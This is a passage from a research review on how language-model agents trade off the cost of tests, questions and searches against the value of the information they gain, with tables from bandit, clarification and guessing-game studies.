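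The version without the odds always ran a test before its first code run at all four ratios, as the original model had before training. Versions with the odds sometimes ran code first, but tested first more often as the cost of running code rose. Average reward was 0.259 without the odds and 0.268 with them.

The published rewards and differences between methods are enough to calculate the results at each ratio. Two fixed plans provide a comparison, one that runs all three tests and then the code, and one that uses the odds to run code first.

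| Price of a code run, in tests | All tests, then code | Code first | Trained without odds | Trained with odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.298 | 0.367 | 0.360 | 0.382 |
| 1 | 0.264 | 0.309 | 0.303 | 0.315 |
| 2 | 0.213 | 0.215 | 0.227 | 0.230 |
| 4 | 0.149 | 0.118 | 0.148 | 0.147 |

This is close to a direct observation of a fixed exploratory routine. The agent could read the cost of running code, had trained at every ratio used in the test, and received its training reward after deductions. Running code first was clearly the better of the two fixed plans when the cost was low and clearly the worse when it was high, yet the agent did not change its first move. It also lagged furthest behind the version given the odds when the cost was low, and the difference was statistically significant only at ratios of 0.5 and 1.

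The routine was somewhat flexible. Training reduced the average number of tests from 2.67 to 2.13, and an agent could always make the same first move yet run fewer tests when they were relatively expensive. The routine earned at most 0.022 less reward on average than the version that had the odds, so training provided only a weak incentive to change it.

### Weighing the price or estimating the odds

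An agent that correctly weighs the reward it loses by testing can still make the same first move every time if it misjudges its uncertainty. In one published example, a file named "must_eu.csv" has an 85% chance of using semicolons, a 59% chance of using double quotation marks and a 61% chance of having no skipped row. Code based on the most likely format therefore works 30% of the time. Each test leaves 77% of the reward.

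Suppose a failed run reveals only that the guess was wrong. If a code run costs half as much as a test, the best plan that starts with code earns about 0.70 on average, and the best plan that starts with a test earns about 0.61. If a code run costs as much as four tests, starting with code earns 0.15 and starting with a test earns 0.19, so the agent should test first. But an agent that considered all 12 formats equally likely should start with a test at either cost, because an initial code run would have only a one in twelve chance of success.

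So the trained agent may have weighed the stated costs sensibly without having learned how filenames relate to file formats. The 1,400 training files contained enough information to learn this, since the small model learned the odds from them. But the small model was given the correct format of every file during training, while the agent received only its test results, its code's output and its final reward, which makes the relationship harder to learn.

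Ding and colleagues found support for this explanation when they gave the agent trained with odds three other sets of odds. When every option had equal odds, its reward fell from 0.269 to 0.251. When the odds put 95% confidence in wrong options, it ran code 2.26 times per task instead of 1.46 and earned 0.203. The odds in the prompt therefore influenced what the agent did, and the benefit depended on the odds being informative.

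The agent's written reasoning is less conclusive. Given a file whose name ended in ".tsv", the version trained without odds wrote that the columns were probably separated by tabs, but still tested the delimiter to be safe. It did not compare the cost of a test with that of a code run. However, a code run cost four times as much as a test in that example, so testing first may well have been right.

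Researchers could separate the explanations by telling the agent the exact format in the prompt, so that no test could be useful. If the agent still tested first, it would be acting out of habit, because it would have no uncertainty left to misjudge. If it ran code immediately, poor estimates of uncertainty would be the more likely explanation for its earlier behavior.

### Training with the price as an input

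Berant, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Steerable Clarification Policies with Collaborative Self-play*, trained an assistant to decide whether to ask a clarifying question. A user might ask how many basketball championships Louisville has won without saying whether they mean the men's or the women's team. The assistant can guess, give several answers, or ask one question first. Its reward is

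$$R=\text{accuracy}-\alpha\,n-\beta\,w$$

where accuracy runs from 0 to 100, *n* is the number of clarifying questions and *w* is the number of words in the answer. The prompt states the prices α and β. If a question would raise expected accuracy by 10 points and leave the length of the answer unchanged, the assistant should ask it at α = 2 and skip it at α = 20.

Berant and colleagues trained Gemma 2 9B, a 2024 model, at three values of each price. For every query and pair of prices, they simulated many conversations and found which sequence of actions earned the most on average over the query's possible meanings. They then trained the model on the best conversations that followed that sequence. They also gave the task to two newer models, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Gemini 3 Flash, with instructions but no training. The table shows how often each model asked a question.

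| Model | α = 0 | α = 2 | α = 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B, trained | 55% | 43% | 18% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 24% | 34% | 50% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 34% | 30% | 22% |

With one set of weights, the trained model asked less as the price rose. At prices it had not seen in training, its rate of asking was between the rates at the neighboring training prices. A dose-response test is designed to detect this kind of graded response. These results rule out a separate memorized answer for each price, but a smooth curve fitted to the price alone could still produce them.

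Berant and colleagues therefore also looked at individual queries. When α rose from 0 to 20, the best plan sometimes changed from asking to not asking, or the reverse. The trained model made the right change in 45% of those cases, and 49% of the changes it made were right. An agent that ignored the query and asked at random at the trained model's overall rates would also switch from asking to not asking about 45% of the time, so the 45% is no evidence that the model used the query to decide which questions to drop. It did ask more often about ambiguous queries (40%) than unambiguous ones (26%), so its decisions depended partly on what a question was worth. On a set of queries about financial documents, the two percentages were higher (62% and 58%).

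Gemini 2.5 Flash asked questions more often when they became more expensive. Poor estimates of uncertainty can't easily explain this, because a higher price is no reason to ask more often, whatever the assistant believes a question is worth. The failure must involve how the model interprets or weighs the price. Gemini 3 Flash, released later the same year, asked less often as the price rose, without training on the task, but it gave multiple answers so often that its reward on ambiguous queries was even lower. Since the response to price reversed within one generation, current models may not share the failures of Gemini 2.5 or Qwen3-8B.

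### Bandits longer than the training tasks

Chen and colleagues trained language models on 50-pull bandits and tested them at up to 300 pulls, without telling them how many pulls remained. The training objective also put little weight on distant rewards. For models that learned from the bandit's rewards, each pull counted 0.95 times as much as the one before, so all present and future pulls together counted as much as at most 20 undiscounted ones. Training also added an estimate of future reward after pull 50, as if the task continued. In an endless task with a constant discount, the right amount of exploration depends on the agent's beliefs and not on the number of pulls so far. A model that learned this objective perfectly would therefore behave the same way in 50-pull and 300-pull tasks.

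One version earned reward for making the same choice as a UCB rule, and its training gave no weight to later reward. Its written reasoning usually described a formula close to the rule's:

$$\text{average reward}+C\sqrt{\frac{\log(N+1)}{N}}$$

Here *N* is the number of times the model has pulled that arm and *C* sets the size of the bonus. The original rule uses log *t* instead of log(*N* + 1), where *t* counts all pulls so far. With *C* = 1, the original bonus for an arm pulled once is 1.98 after 50 total pulls and 2.39 after 300, so the rule eventually selects a neglected arm again. In the model's version, the bonus stays at 0.83 until the model pulls that arm again, so one bad result can stop it from ever returning to a good arm.

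Chen and colleagues counted how often an agent never chose the best arm again after pull 50 of a 300-pull task. Across only 64 test tasks, the model trained to match UCB did this in five (7.8%), UCB itself in two (3.1%) and the untrained model in none. The two versions trained on reward from the bandit did so in one and two tasks, about as often as UCB.

The untrained model's perfect record doesn't show good exploration either. It chose the arm with the best average so far only 65% of the time, and an agent that keeps choosing other arms will rarely abandon one completely. Over 300 pulls it averaged 0.79 points per pull, compared with 1.05 for the model trained to match UCB. The model trained on the bandit's raw rewards averaged 1.01, which is clearly better than the untrained model but the same as a simple program that always chose the arm with the best average and never gave up immediate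 reward for information.

### Raising the stakes

*Value of Information* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2026) compares two guessing games in which an agent asks yes-or-no questions at the same cost per question. The prize is 1 for identifying the right animal out of 100, and 10 for identifying the right disease out of 15.

The agents were built on GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. The language model estimated how likely each possibility was, proposed questions and predicted the answers, while a separate procedure decided when to stop asking. This procedure calculated how much each question would raise the expected prize, asked the best one if the gain exceeded its price, and otherwise made the agent guess. Because Dong and colleagues imposed this value-of-information rule when they ran the agents, a sensible response to stakes is not evidence that the models learned to respond that way in training.

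| Model | Game and prize | Questions at a price of 0.01 | Questions at a price of 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | Animals, 1 | 11.8 | 11.5 |
| GPT-4.1 | Diseases, 10 | 8.1 | 8.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Animals, 1 | 8.5 | 4.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Diseases, 10 | 7.6 | 7.0 |

When questions became five times as expensive, Gemini asked half as many in the game with the small prize and 8% fewer in the game with the large prize. A bigger drop in the small-prize game is expected, because the higher price is 5% of the small prize but 0.5% of the large one. GPT-4.1 asked nearly the same number of questions as before in both games.

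Comparing the two games gives only weak evidence about the effect of stakes, because the task changed along with the prize. Identifying one of 100 animals takes about seven perfect yes-or-no questions, while identifying one of 15 diseases takes about four. A cleaner test would keep the animal task and change only the prize.

A published example shows how the rule differs from stopping at a fixed level of confidence. At a price of 0.05, the animal game ended after 8 questions, when the model's stated confidence was 55%. The medical game continued after confidence reached 90% at question 9. The leading diagnosis at that point was wrong, and four more questions led to the right one.

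The probabilities behind the rule were unreliable, however. A yes-or-no question can at most double an agent's chance of guessing correctly, so if that chance is 5% and the prize is 1, a question is worth at most 0.05. In the animal example, the calculated value was 0.26 when the model's stated confidence was 5%. The two numbers came from different prompts and can't both be right.

This inconsistency may even have helped. The rule looks only one question ahead, and a single question among 100 equally likely animals raises the expected prize by 0.01. With accurate estimates and a price of 0.05 per question, the rule would stop before asking anything, even though seven good questions would cost 0.35 and secure a prize of 1. Inflated estimates can keep the rule asking questions through this early stage, when no single question seems worth its price.

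At high prices, the same inflation does harm. When each question cost 0.2, the Gemini agent averaged −0.96, while an agent that asked nothing scored 0. With accurate estimates, every question the rule chose would have been worth more than its price on average, so the rule could not have done worse than asking nothing. An agent can therefore buy too much information because it overestimates what it will learn, even when a rule, rather than the model, compares value with price.

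As a control, Chen and colleagues included a set of bandits with all rewards scaled up together. The arm spread and the reward noise rose by the same factor, which leaves optimal exploration unchanged. Their UCB rule became greedier in these bandits because its bonus stayed the same size while the rewards grew. The models trained to imitate the rule agreed with it more often here, because greedier choices were easier for them to match. An agent that learned from such a rule could seem to explore less when stakes rise, even though the value of information relative to the reward given up to get it had not changed.

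### Rewarding exploration directly

Hua, Yue and Ren (2026), in *Learning to Explore*, built the comparison between value and delay into the training reward. They trained vision-language models with 2 to 8 billion parameters to operate phones, websites and simulated homes. At each step, the agent writes down what it wants to find out and keeps a memory of what it has seen. Its exploration reward is

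$$\max\left\{p(e,m\mid s,\text{success}),\ \gamma^2\,p(e,[m,s']\mid s,\text{success})\right\}$$

where *e* is the exploration plan, *m* the memory, *s* the current state and *s*′ the newly observed one. The first term measures how typical the current plan and memory are of successful attempts from that state. The second asks the same about the memory with the new observation added. A separate model, also trained, estimates both. The factor γ² accounts for the two steps it takes to make an observation and use it. With γ = 0.9, a new observation increases the reward only if it raises the estimate by more than 23%.

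Agents trained this way may explore selectively because they have learned the designers' formula. That makes them useful tools but weak evidence on whether ordinary reward leads agents to seek information as a means to an end. Comparing otherwise identical agents trained with and without this term would help answer that question.

Hua and colleagues also tried telling agents to explore when they reached an unfamiliar state. This instruction doesn't help an agent that can't tell when exploring is useful, and its effect varied between training methods. Models trained with LaMer, which credits early attempts for later success, did worse at all three sizes, and their success on phone tasks fell by 3 to 5 percentage points.

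Cruder rewards can make an agent search too much or too little. *ProMMSearchAgent* (2026) reports that an agent built on Qwen2.5-VL-7B searched on nearly 100% of questions when training rewarded each step of the search process, whether or not the search was useful. When training instead cut the reward by 10% if the agent searched at all, the agent searched too little on difficult questions. This penalty was the same for one search as for several, so it did not discourage further searches after the first.

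Unanswerable questions roughly approximate the control in which information is useless. In *Over-Searching in Search-Augmented Large Language Models* (2026), access to search raised accuracy on answerable questions by an average of 24% but made models 12.8% worse at declining to answer unanswerable ones. Many models searched repeatedly on unanswerable questions, and more reasoning made this worse. These questions match the control only roughly because the models did not know in advance which ones had no answer, and a first search could reasonably help them find out. It is harder to justify continuing after the first few searches found nothing.
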